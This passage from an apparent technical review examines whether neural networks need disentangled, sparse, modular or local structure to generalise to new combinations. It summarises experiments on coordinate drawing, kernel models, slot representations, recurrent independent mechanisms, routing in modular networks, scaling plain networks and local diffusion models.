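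Given coordinates inside the square, the networks drew several dots instead of one. For x = 14 and y = 14, the output resembled training images with x = 14 overlaid on training images with y = 14. The networks had used each coordinate to retrieve examples but hadn't learned to combine the two into one position.

To see where the separation was lost, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responds to small steps in x and y. Let g_xx and g_yy be the squared lengths of the changes that these steps cause in the layer's activities, and g_xy the inner product of the two changes. Their score is

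factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

The score is 1 when the two changes are perpendicular, as in the geometry that Uselis and colleagues derived, and ½ when they are identical. It fell gradually through the layers. The later layers did not keep x and y separate inside the central square, which training had never required them to do.

In one fix, Liang and colleagues changed the architecture to give each value of x and each value of y its own N by N grid of learned numbers, so the network had to represent each coordinate as an image before combining the two. They added one penalty that favours low-rank grids, which are sums of a few simple row-and-column patterns, and another that discourages variation along those patterns. The grids then developed stripes, and the network drew correct dots even when the untrained region was a corner of the image. The rank penalty alone helped only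 slightly. This may be because a stripe with a gap in the untrained region has the same rank as a complete stripe, so only the other penalty would fill the gap.

The other repair changed the training data by adding images of full vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing one coordinate by itself. From stripes alone, the network learned to draw crosses in the untrained region, and adding a small number of dots from elsewhere in the image was enough for it to draw dots there. To place 90% of dots correctly, a network trained only on dots needed a number of images that grew roughly as N³, where N is the width of the image. With stripes, the number grew only in proportion to N. Doubling the width therefore requires about eight times as much data without stripes and twice as much with them.

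In both repairs, a coordinate that started in its own input units became a pattern spread over a whole row or column of the image. The network needed to process the factors separately in a form that suited the output, which is different from having one unit per factor. However, this is a toy task, and Liang and colleagues don't claim the same repairs will work everywhere.

### Adding up values for familiar parts

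Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) explain more generally why good codes can fail in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* They study *kernel models*, in which the representation is fixed and training fits only a linear readout, using the smallest weights that match the data. Networks in lazy training behave approximately like this. They assume that the inner product of two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share, such as colour or shape. Rotation preserves inner products, so the results apply equally to a localised code and its dense rotated copies.

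For an input with components a and b, the output of such a model on the training data has the form

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term is a value for the specific pair, which lets the model memorise any training set. For a pair not seen in training, that term is missing, so the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b). With three or more components, the model can also add values for smaller combinations it has seen, such as a colour with a shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

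Some tasks are therefore impossible for these models. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all missing from training, then

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values. The model can't give high scores to AC and DF and low scores to AF and DC. The words "wig" and "leg" defeated a weighted sum of letters for the same reason.

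The model can get addition wrong even though addition has the right form. Suppose it must add two whole numbers between −4 and 4, and every training example includes a zero. For 3 + 0, the representation has a unit for "the first number is 3" and another for "3 and 0 together". Let their squared activities be 0.4 and 0.2. The unit for "the second number is 0" gets no weight, because the positive and negative examples cancel out. The smallest weights that fit split the answer in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the unit for 3 contributes 2 and the unit for the pair contributes 1. Likewise, in 0 + 4 the unit for 4 contributes 2.67 and the unit for the pair contributes 1.33.

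When the model is then asked for 3 + 4, it outputs 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of 7, because the unit for "3 and 4 together" was never trained. Every new answer is two thirds of its correct value, although every training answer is perfect. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*, because part of what the model should have learned about each number has gone into remembering pairs. More varied training examples reduce the leak. If training includes every pair with a −1, 0 or 1 in it, the output for 3 + 4 is 6. A representation without units for pairs avoids the leak, but it can't learn tasks where the combination matters.

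The other failure, *shortcut bias*, appears when a misleading rule fits most of the training data. In one task, an input has two features, each belonging to class A or B, and a context that determines which feature gives the answer.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | A | A |
| A | B | A | B |
| B | B | B | B |
| B | A (held out) | B | A |

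The rule "A in context 1, B in context 2" ignores both features but gives the right answer in four of the six training cases. A model can adopt this rule and memorise the other two, but it then scores 0% on the two held-out cases, where the rule is wrong. A kernel model can solve this task by adding values for each pair of context and feature, but whether it does depends on how strongly the representation encodes those pairs. In the theory, changing the network's depth or nonlinearity can switch the result between 0% and 100%. This sensitivity may explain why studies of disentanglement disagree so much.

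Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, even though training changed every layer. When the networks added pairs of pictured digits or objects, their outputs for new pairs were too close to zero. On the hardest version of the context task, they scored below chance. The theory's limits don't apply to such networks, which can in principle learn rules that aren't additive.

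### Better scores and larger codes

Defenders of disentanglement can reply that many of the early models weren't disentangled and that the usual scores failed to show it. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) addresses the problem with the scores, but in its own tests, accuracy in classifying new combinations of shape and size was often no better than guessing, and linear readouts did worse than nonlinear ones. Better scores also wouldn't change the results of the experiments that supplied the true factors.

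Another reply is that one number is too little to represent a factor. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, gave each factor a group of units instead of one. They trained on 10% of the factor combinations in a set of three-dimensional scenes and tested linear readouts on the rest. Switching to groups raised accuracy from 39% to 96% for FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between the units, and raised its DCI disentanglement score from 0.44 to 0.55. For another method, β-TCVAE, accuracy rose from 47% to 98%, but the DCI score fell from 0.65 to 0.31.

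The second result suggests that much of the improvement came from the larger code rather than from disentanglement. Plain autoencoders, which are not trained to disentangle factors, also generalised better as their codes grew. When codes were the same size, training for disentanglement improved the prediction of numerical values but made classification worse.

Yang and colleagues also built artificial codes from the true factors, and these give a more direct answer about necessity.

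| Artificial code | Variance explained (R²) | Accuracy | DCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per factor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Same code, mixed by a random matrix | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| One unit per factor, but rescaled and shifted differently for test images | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The mixed code is dense and generalises almost perfectly to new combinations, which confirms that generalising under this shift doesn't in principle require a localised code. The code in the last row is almost perfectly disentangled but generalises badly, because the same value means different things in training and in the test.

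The failures of disentangled models show that a localised code is not sufficient for generalising out of distribution, but it may still be necessary. Montero and colleagues suggested that a network may also need a mechanism that binds factors together while keeping them independent. Their harder tests can't settle whether a localised code is necessary, because no model passed them, with or without one.

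Whether ordinary training can find a dense code that generalises within a given budget depends on the task. In the robot experiment, every policy for the touching task brought the finger within 5 cm of the new sphere on average, as long as the sphere had a familiar colour. Some of these policies used encoders with low disentanglement and others used encoders with high disentanglement, so that shift didn't require a localised code. For new combinations, Montero and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results. In one, a network that recalled lists of words succeeded only when it had developed units for individual letters. In the other, networks that invented a language generalised with or without a disentangled code, provided the training data were rich enough.

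### One vector per object

Another reply is that structured codes need structured processing. The decoder in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) copies the code to every position in the image, appends the coordinates of that position, and applies the same filters everywhere. Trained on circles that never appeared in the middle of the image, it generalised almost perfectly to circles there. Liang and colleagues' unmodified networks failed on a very similar task, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

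*Object-centric* models assign regions of an image to a few vectors called *slots*, so that each slot tends to describe one object. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compared slots with the dense features the slots were learned from. The dense features were 256 vectors per image from a small version of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained vision model. The object-centric version had seven slots per image. Transformers with two or five layers then learned to answer questions about the images.

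In one of Kapl and colleagues' three artificial worlds, shape, size and material define 192 possible objects. The team kept 20% of these for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the unseen objects.

| Share of objects in training | Dense, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Dense, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
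| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped the smaller transformer considerably, but the dense features did better with five layers and varied training data. In the other two worlds, the largest gain from slots was 1.6 percentage points. Slots also did better with fewer training images. In one world, the dense features needed 1.5 times as much compute to match the slots' best result on the most varied training set, and with three times as much they were 3.5 points ahead. This is the pattern to expect if the structure helps when resources are limited but is not needed in principle.

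Compressing the dense features to seven vectors with an ordinary attention layer usually made them worse, so the slot model's advantage isn't due to size alone. But the slot model, unlike DINOv2, had extra training on images from each artificial world, and the comparison of computation covers only the question-answering stage. Kapl and colleagues also gave a transformer the true properties of every object. It answered nearly all questions correctly after training on 80% of the objects, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. So even in this more realistic task, a perfect description of the scene wasn't enough for good generalisation.

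Each slot is a vector of 256 numbers that describes an object's shape, size and material together, so it is not a localised code for a single factor either. The test used new combinations of those same properties. The arrangement is closer to the 1986 proposal of separate modules with a dense code inside each.

Slots have done worse than dense features on ordinary photographs. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected both to pretrained language models and tested them on standard benchmarks, which don't hold out particular combinations. On a test that involved locating a described object, DINOv2's dense features scored 67.4 with one language model, and three slot methods scored between 35.5 and 45.1.

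Much of the loss came from how the slots encode each object, not from how the image was divided into objects. Dey and colleagues kept the regions found by one slot method but replaced each slot with the average of the dense features in its region. A linear readout then classified objects correctly 61% of the time, compared with 49% for the original slots. When two methods both used averaged features, the one that divided images into objects more accurately also gave better answers to questions about them.

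## Modular networks compared with plain ones at increasing scale

Slots keep the descriptions of objects apart, but in the experiments above a single transformer processed all of them. A modular network also divides up the processing, so that separate parts handle separate operations. If a shift changes only a few causal mechanisms, most of those parts should keep working. In a plain, or monolithic, network, every unit in one layer can influence every unit in the next. Modular networks had clear early successes against small plain ones, but the results differ when the modules have to find their own roles, and differ again when the plain network gets more varied training data.

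### Modules that wait their turn

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, which serves as its memory, from each step to the next. In the usual design, every unit of the state can affect every other. If the sequence comes from k unrelated processes, keeping them fully apart would require a fraction (k − 1)/k of those connections to be exactly zero, which is five sixths for six processes. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built the separation into the network instead. Their design splits the state into modules, each with its own weights, and repeats four operations at every step:

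1. Each module uses attention to score how relevant the current input is to it, compared with a blank input of zeros.
2. The network activates a fixed number of modules, such as four out of six, choosing those that attend least to the blank.
3. Each active module updates its own state. Inactive modules keep theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, again through attention.

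This is sparse activation at the level of modules, each of which can still use a dense code.

In one test, the networks had to read ten digits, wait through a run of blanks, and then reproduce the digits. They were trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. The modular network's error (cross-entropy) stayed at 0.00, while the error of an LSTM with the same number of units, the standard recurrent network of the time, rose from 0.00 to 3.56. A transformer's error reached 0.54. The modular network's advantage may be that a module that stays inactive during the blanks holds the same values after 200 of them as after 50.

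In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
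| LSTM | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The first three rows are the most informative, because only the number of active modules differs between them. The network with four active modules did much better than the one with six, which supports sparse activation. But the network with five did worse than the one with six, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with sparsity. With only three runs per network, some of these differences may be due to chance.

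After training on videos of four bouncing balls, the modular network also predicted the motion of six to eight balls more accurately than an LSTM did. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly narrowed the gap. When an agent had to fetch an object, new kinds of distracting object lowered the modular network's performance much less than the LSTM's.

These comparisons replace one whole architecture with another, so they don't show which component helped. When Goyal and colleagues removed the competition for input from a version that played Atari games, its scores fell substantially but were still higher than the LSTM's. So some of the advantage must have come from other parts of the design.

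### Separating modules from routing

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, took the ingredients apart using artificial tasks whose correct modules they knew. In the simplest task, a network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which of R rules applies. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. Other tasks used sequences and could apply a different rule at each position. The modular networks had one module per rule and combined the modules' outputs as

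ŷ = p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + … + p_R ŷ_R

where the weights p add up to one. Choosing these weights is called *routing*. The four models differ in how they do it, and each row of the table changes one thing from the row above.

| Model | Routing | What the change isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monolithic | None, since there is one large network | |
| Modular | Learned from the numbers and the label | Dividing the network into modules |
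| Modular-op | Learned from the label only | Hiding irrelevant information from the router |
| GT-Modular | Supplied: weight 1 for the correct module | Replacing learned routing with correct routing |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Every training step used fresh data, so no model was short of examples. For the OOD tests, they gave x a larger variance or changed the sequence length.

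Dividing the network into modules usually improved performance, in and out of distribution, but often only slightly. Hiding the numbers from the router helped more, and the models with correct routing performed best in most comparisons. With only a few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well as the others and sometimes better. Correct routing gave a large benefit only when there were many rules.

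Learned routing fell short partly because of *collapse*, in which some modules go unused while others cover several rules. One of their measures of collapse is

1 − R · min p(m)

where p(m) is module m's average share of the routing weight. With four modules, this is 0 if each gets a quarter of the weight and 1 if any module gets none. Collapse increased with the number of rules, so learned routing worked worst where good routing mattered most. It happened even when the router saw nothing but the label, although the label alone determines the correct module.

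Preventing collapse is not enough either, because random routing uses all modules equally but no module specialises in a rule. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further biases to divide the work correctly between modules. They did not tune the training settings for each model, so better training might narrow the gap between learned and correct routing.

### Multiplication as a rival explanation

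Correct routing may help with larger inputs for a reason that has little to do with sparsity. A plain ReLU network that receives the rule label as an extra input computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. Its slopes therefore have a maximum, and switching the label can change its output by no more than a fixed amount, however large the other inputs are. Suppose rule 1 is x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ − x₂. The correct answers differ by 6 when x₂ is 3, and by 600 when x₂ is 300. If switching the label can change the output by at most 50, the network must be wrong by at least 275 on one of the rules at x₂ = 300.

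A modular network can avoid this error because it multiplies each module's output by a weight that depends on the label. But the weights don't have to be sparse. ŷ is the inner product of the weight vector and the vector of module outputs, so applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves ŷ unchanged. After a suitable rotation, every weight is nonzero and every entry in the rotated output vector mixes the outputs of several modules.

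If x₂ is unbounded, the task requires multiplication, which a plain ReLU network cannot perform exactly. Over a limited range, a large enough plain network can approximate the modular one as closely as desired, and any difference between them comes from the solutions they learn in training. Comparing the modular network with a dense network that can multiply its inputs would help separate the effect of multiplication from that of modules.

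### Undoing several kinds of damage

The tasks so far apply one rule at a time. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether modules can be combined. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. The test pictures had two to six of these corruptions at once, in 160 combinations.

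The modular classifier started as an ordinary network trained on clean pictures. Mason and colleagues then froze it and trained one extra module for each corruption to turn the hidden representation of a corrupted picture into that of its clean version. For a picture that was both blurred and inverted, they applied the blur module and the inversion module in sequence. They compared this classifier with two plain networks trained on all the single corruptions. One of these had an extra objective that rewarded similar representations for different versions of the same picture.

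The plain networks did far better than chance on pairs of corruptions and fairly well on triples, but they rarely beat chance on combinations of five or six. The modular classifier had higher average accuracy in nearly every case across handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces. Rewarding similar representations helped only a little.

However, the modular classifier had a large advantage because it was given a list of the corruptions in each test picture. This resembles the supplied routing in Mittal and colleagues' experiment. A fairer comparison would give the plain networks the same list. Mason and colleagues also ran each experiment with three random seeds and selected the seed with "the most pedagogical results" for their main comparison. With another seed, the modular classifier did better in some cases but substantially worse on faces, mainly because training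 had put the modules in different layers. Choosing a good layer was hard because a choice that made little difference to accuracy on single corruptions could make a large difference on combinations.

### Why language models have experts

Some large language models are modular too. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, certain layers consist of many parallel blocks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. A layer with 64 experts that uses two per token stores the weights of all 64 but does the arithmetic for only two.

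Two well-known papers from 2021, both cited by Mittal and colleagues, justified this design by its efficiency. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer subtitled their paper on Switch Transformers "Scaling to trillion parameter models with simple and efficient sparsity", and the paper on Google's GLaM described "efficient scaling of language models". Makers of later models may have had other reasons. But a company that wants more parameters for the same computation has a good reason to use experts whether or not they improve OOD generalisation. The design's popularity is therefore weak evidence that generalisation needs sparse activation.

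Experts also do not necessarily correspond to meaningful operations. The Switch Transformer includes a load-balancing term that encourages the router to use all experts about equally. This counters collapse, but the random routing showed that modules can be used equally without specialising.

### Plain networks with more tasks

A plain network might eventually learn to recombine familiar parts if it trained on enough combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with tasks made from M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ. A task selects up to K modules, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up. The correct output for an input x is

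y = Ω ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) x)

where z is 0 for modules the task doesn't use, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. With 32 modules, there are 906,192 ways to select six, so a network can't practise every task.

The learner was a fully connected ReLU network, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units (about 3.2 million weights). It received x and a description of the task, and nothing in its architecture corresponded to the modules. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks and tested the network on them.

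Generalisation to the held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for good performance (an R² above 0.95) increased much more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, from roughly 100,000 to more than ten million weights, even though they have more room to memorise the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found the same trends in a different set of tasks, where an agent moves around a grid and its preferences are combinations of simpler ones.

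They also varied how they described the task to the network, which directly tests localised codes. One description was the list z, with one number per module. Another was a rotated copy of z, which spreads each module over many numbers. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the network scored an R² of 1.00 on new tasks with either description. In the grid tasks, accuracy was 92% with either. Even when the network was given only examples of the task's inputs and outputs as the description, R² was 0.97.

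### How a plain network can avoid memorising

The number of units needed to memorise every task grows with the number of combinations. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a much smaller solution exists. For a fixed accuracy, its number of units grows only in proportion to M.

Their construction first adds up the selected weight matrices, which is easy because the sum is linear in z. It then has to multiply the resulting weights by the input. A ReLU network can't multiply exactly, but it can use the identity

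w·x = ((w + x)² − (w − x)²) / 4

and approximate each square by a chain of straight pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1, a chain of n equal pieces is off by at most 1/(4n²), so ten pieces give an error of at most 0.0025. The construction works for every combination of modules, because the same units do the multiplication whichever modules the task selects.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs, which is necessary because of the limits of ReLU networks on very large inputs. It also shows only that a small solution exists, not that training will find it. The experiments suggest that training often finds a solution that generalises about as well as the theorem's construction, although nobody has shown that the trained networks use that construction.

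The trained networks' hidden layers did contain information about the modules. A linear readout of a hidden layer could recover z for new tasks, with an R² between 0.90 and 0.99 in the experiment with 16 modules. Readouts were less accurate in networks that generalised poorly, even when those networks had received z directly as input, so their later layers had lost some of the information. The readouts used ridge regression, which makes the same predictions if the code is rotated, so their success doesn't show that each module had its own unit.

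### When more tasks don't help

The choice of training tasks mattered as well as their number. With 16 modules and up to three per task, generalisation suffered in three situations:

- *A missing module.* If no training task uses a module, the network can't learn what it does.
- *Separate groups.* If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data and still disagree about a task that combines modules 3 and 12.
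- *Rare modules.* If a module appears in very few training tasks, the network can memorise those tasks instead of learning the module.

A modular architecture would not in general solve the first two problems, because the training data don't determine the correct answer. When some modules are rare, the data do contain the necessary information, and a better inductive bias might help the network use it. Having a few unusually common modules did no harm.

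Plain transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks did, so Redhardt and colleagues accept that architecture affects how much data a network needs. They dispute only the claim that compositional generalisation requires modules or something similar.

They also cite an earlier success with a standard transformer, Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Here, the bias towards recombining parts came from the choice of training tasks rather than from special modules.

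### More pictures or more combinations

Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks an explicit description of each task. A vision network has to extract the relevant concepts from the pixels, which may be harder. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied this case by separately varying the number of pictures and the number of combinations.

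Suppose each picture has one of n colours and one of n shapes. Training includes each colour with only k of the shapes, and each shape with only k of the colours, so it covers nk of the n² combinations. The network, usually a ResNet-50, is then tested on naming the colour and the shape in the remaining combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations but much lower on new ones. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78%.

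Adding more pictures of the same combinations barely helped. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones after the training set grew from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures. But k = 1 is an extreme case, because each colour appears with only one shape. If all red objects are circles, the network can infer the colour from the shape. More red circles wouldn't reveal this mistake, and neither would a localised code.

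More varied training data made a large difference. When Uselis and colleagues kept the number of pictures fixed and increased the number of colours and shapes, accuracy on new combinations rose. It also rose when they kept the number of values fixed and included more of the combinations. They describe three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on new combinations | Representation |
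| --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 10% | Near chance | Concepts hard to read out |
| About 25–75% | 60–80% | Concepts readable, but not yet close to sums |
| Above about 75% | Over 90% on most datasets | Close to sums, with nearly perpendicular directions |

The same researchers later derived the last row's geometry from their three requirements. Here it emerged in a network without built-in modules, once the data were varied enough. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose which version of each network to keep.

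They also proved that if the representation is already an exact sum of vectors for each value, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear readout needs to be trained on each value in only two combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. Training a whole network took far more combinations, so most of them are needed to learn the representation. A bias that produced such a representation from fewer combinations could save a lot of data.

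Pretraining on large collections of images provided part of that saving. CLIP and DINO models did better than networks trained from scratch, but they still made errors on new combinations and improved when their readouts were trained on more combinations. Even LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

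### Larger networks on the same data

Making a network larger without adding data has helped less. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses a set of visual reasoning puzzles, tested Redhardt and colleagues' suggestion by training transformers with one million, five million and 25 million parameters on 100,000 examples each. The larger ones were not noticeably better at new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found that size helped when there was enough data, so the two results are compatible if 100,000 examples were too few for these puzzles.

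Earlier work on language showed similar signs. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that, after further training on examples, larger pretrained models were generally no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, at translating new kinds of sentence into formal commands. When the models received the examples in their prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

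More recent language models have done better on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. The smallest model then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers within 32 attempts. In a separate test, training excluded every solution of the form A/B + C and its extensions to four numbers, but the model still produced such solutions. The models' original training text probably contained similar expressions, so these patterns were new only relative to the reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't include a modular model, so it doesn't show whether modules would have helped.

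### What a successful plain network refutes

Redhardt and colleagues' experiments refute the claim that compositional generalisation needs a modular architecture in principle, as well as some claims about what it needs with a given amount of compute. On these tasks, a fully connected network with a few million weights succeeded after at most about ten minutes of training on one graphics card. It did equally well with the rotated task descriptions, so it didn't need a localised code in its input.

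It is unclear whether the plain network needed sparse or localised representations in its hidden layers, because a plain architecture permits dense representations but doesn't guarantee them. Training may have divided the network into parts that handle different modules, as Lepori, Serre and Pavlick reported for some plain networks in 2023. Many of the ReLU units may also have been inactive for any one input. Redhardt and colleagues did not check for either, and rotating the hidden layers couldn't have settled the question, because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

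The experiments also don't show that a network can do without sparse dependence when the task itself is sparse. Each task used at most three of the 16 modules, so a correct solution could not depend on the other 13 or more. Similarly, the name of the colour in Uselis and colleagues' pictures should depend only on the colour.

The claim that modules are needed at a given budget is more plausible for tasks with many input dimensions. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), the number of examples a plain network needs tends to grow with the task's effective number of dimensions, while on controlled benchmarks a modular network whose parts match those of the task can need only a constant number. If so, for some tasks a fixed amount of data will be enough for the matched network but not for the plain one.

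But the matched network is built with the task already divided into parts, while the plain one has to learn that division. Even with the right number of modules and unlimited data, Mittal and colleagues' modular networks often failed to learn which module should do what. A modular architecture is therefore most likely to reduce the data needed when its designer already knows the structure of the task, as Mason and colleagues did with their six corruptions. When that structure is unknown, more varied training data may help more.

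## Adding locality to networks that fail on longer or larger inputs

A designer who doesn't know which modules a task requires may still know that distant parts of an input are largely unrelated. The designer can build this into a network by adding locality, a form of sparse dependence in which each output depends only on nearby pixels or tokens. Researchers have tried this on image generators that failed to draw more objects than their training images contained, and related changes on transformers that failed on longer sequences. Comparing results on the same task with and without the restriction gives better evidence about what causes generalisation than a correlation between sparsity and accuracy does.

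### How diffusion models produce new images

Many image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds more and more random noise to each image, and a network learns to reverse the process. To produce an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. To do this it needs the *score* (the gradient of log p(x)), which is the direction in which changing the pixel values of a noisy image x increases its probability fastest.

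Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle, which is that a network with a perfect score could only reproduce its training images. If those images are y₁, y₂, …, the exact score is

score(x) = [w₁(a·y₁ − x) + w₂(a·y₂ − x) + …] / σ²

where a is the factor by which the process has faded the images, σ² is the variance of the noise, and wᵢ is the probability that x started out as yᵢ. Each training image pulls x towards itself. As x approaches one of them, that image's w increases and its pull gets stronger, until x becomes a copy of it.

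Trained networks do produce new images, so they must compute something else. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score for a network whose output at each pixel depends only on the patch around that pixel. The formula stays the same, except that each pixel has its own values of w, which depend on how well the training images match x within the patch. One corner of the image can then come from one training image and the opposite corner from another, making a mosaic of patches. With 1,000 training images and two regions too far apart to influence each other, up to a million combinations are possible.

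Convolutional networks also treat every position alike, so patches can move to new places. Without locality, however, this property would produce only shifted copies of training images. Once Kamb and Ganguli had fitted the patch size for each noise level, their formula predicted the individual images that trained networks produced. For purely convolutional networks, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets. It was about 0.77 on small photographs when the networks also had self-attention, which lets distant pixels influence each other. Locality can also cause errors, because a patch around one leg contains no information about how many legs the animal has elsewhere. Kamb and Ganguli attribute the wrong numbers of limbs in generated images to too much locality late in the generation process.

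*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reproduced the behaviour of trained networks fairly closely by combining local denoisers. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that this locality comes from the statistics of the images rather than the architecture. If so, a network could learn to be local without any built-in restriction.

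### When the correct score is local

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extended this idea to generators that follow instructions, such as labels that specify where to draw objects. In a *local conditional score*, the value at each pixel depends only on a limited set of pixels and labels. For example, the score in the bottom left corner might depend only on the pixels and labels in that corner.

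Bradley proved that scores of this kind are equivalent to one type of compositional structure. Suppose each label j controls its own set of pixels Mⱼ, and these sets don't overlap. The structure requires that

p(x | labels) = p(x_rest) × p(x_M₁ | label 1) × p(x_M₂ | label 2) × …

where x_rest is the pixels that no active label controls. The distribution of images has this form exactly when the score at each pixel in Mⱼ depends only on label j and the pixels in Mⱼ, and the score at background pixels depends only on the background.

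The proof works because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Changing a pixel in M₁ affects only one term of that sum, so the score in M₁ does not depend on anything outside M₁. Conversely, if no pixel in M₂ affects the score in M₁, the log-probability has no term that mixes the two sets, so it is a sum of separate terms and the probability is a product.

The independence assumption rules out objects that cast shadows on each other or partly hide each other, and both happen in Bradley's test images. A weaker version of the theorem allows approximate independence and shows that the approximation improves as noise increases. A local score could therefore place the objects correctly in the early, noisy steps, before details such as shadows matter.

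If images have this structure, any network that computes the exact score for nine objects must have sparse dependence. The theorem doesn't restrict how the network's hidden units encode the score, and it doesn't show that a network trained on three objects will compute the correct score for nine.

### Asking for more objects

To test this, Bradley trained models on artificial scenes of simple solid objects, with 500,000 images for each number of objects. The models had the same architecture, with 124 million weights, but received the locations in three formats:

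- *Full grid*: a 16 by 16 grid marks the location of every object.
- *Single-label grid*: the same kind of grid marks only one object, chosen at random.
- *List*: a list with ten slots gives the coordinates of every object, in randomly chosen slots.

Bradley then rebuilt the single-label and list models to enforce locality. The rebuilt models process an image as overlapping patches, each measuring five by five grid cells and covering about a tenth of the image. For each patch, the network receives only the patch's position and the pixels and labels inside it, and the program keeps only the central cell of the output. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw.

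| Model | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full grid | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Single-label grid | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Single-label grid, local | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List, local | not tested | 9 | not tested |

After training on images of one to three objects, the ordinary single-label and list models worked only up to two and three objects respectively, while their local versions worked up to nine. Even when the whole image contains nine objects, a patch seldom contains more than a training image did, so enforcing locality breaks an unfamiliar request into mostly familiar pieces. When Bradley enlarged the single-label model's patches to the size of the whole image, the failure returned, so the improvement came from the small patches and not from other parts of the new procedure.

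The scoring standard is generous. A model passes at K objects if at least half of its images contain K objects and at least 90% contain K − 2 or more. The published figures make sense only if images with extra objects count as successes. When asked for nine objects, the local single-label model drew exactly nine in 34% of images and ten in 31%. The local list model drew nine or more in only 43%, so its score of nine seems slightly too high. It also often put objects in the wrong places, even with three or fewer objects. Still, both local models did far better than the ordinary versions, which hardly ever drew more than three.

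### A model that became local without help

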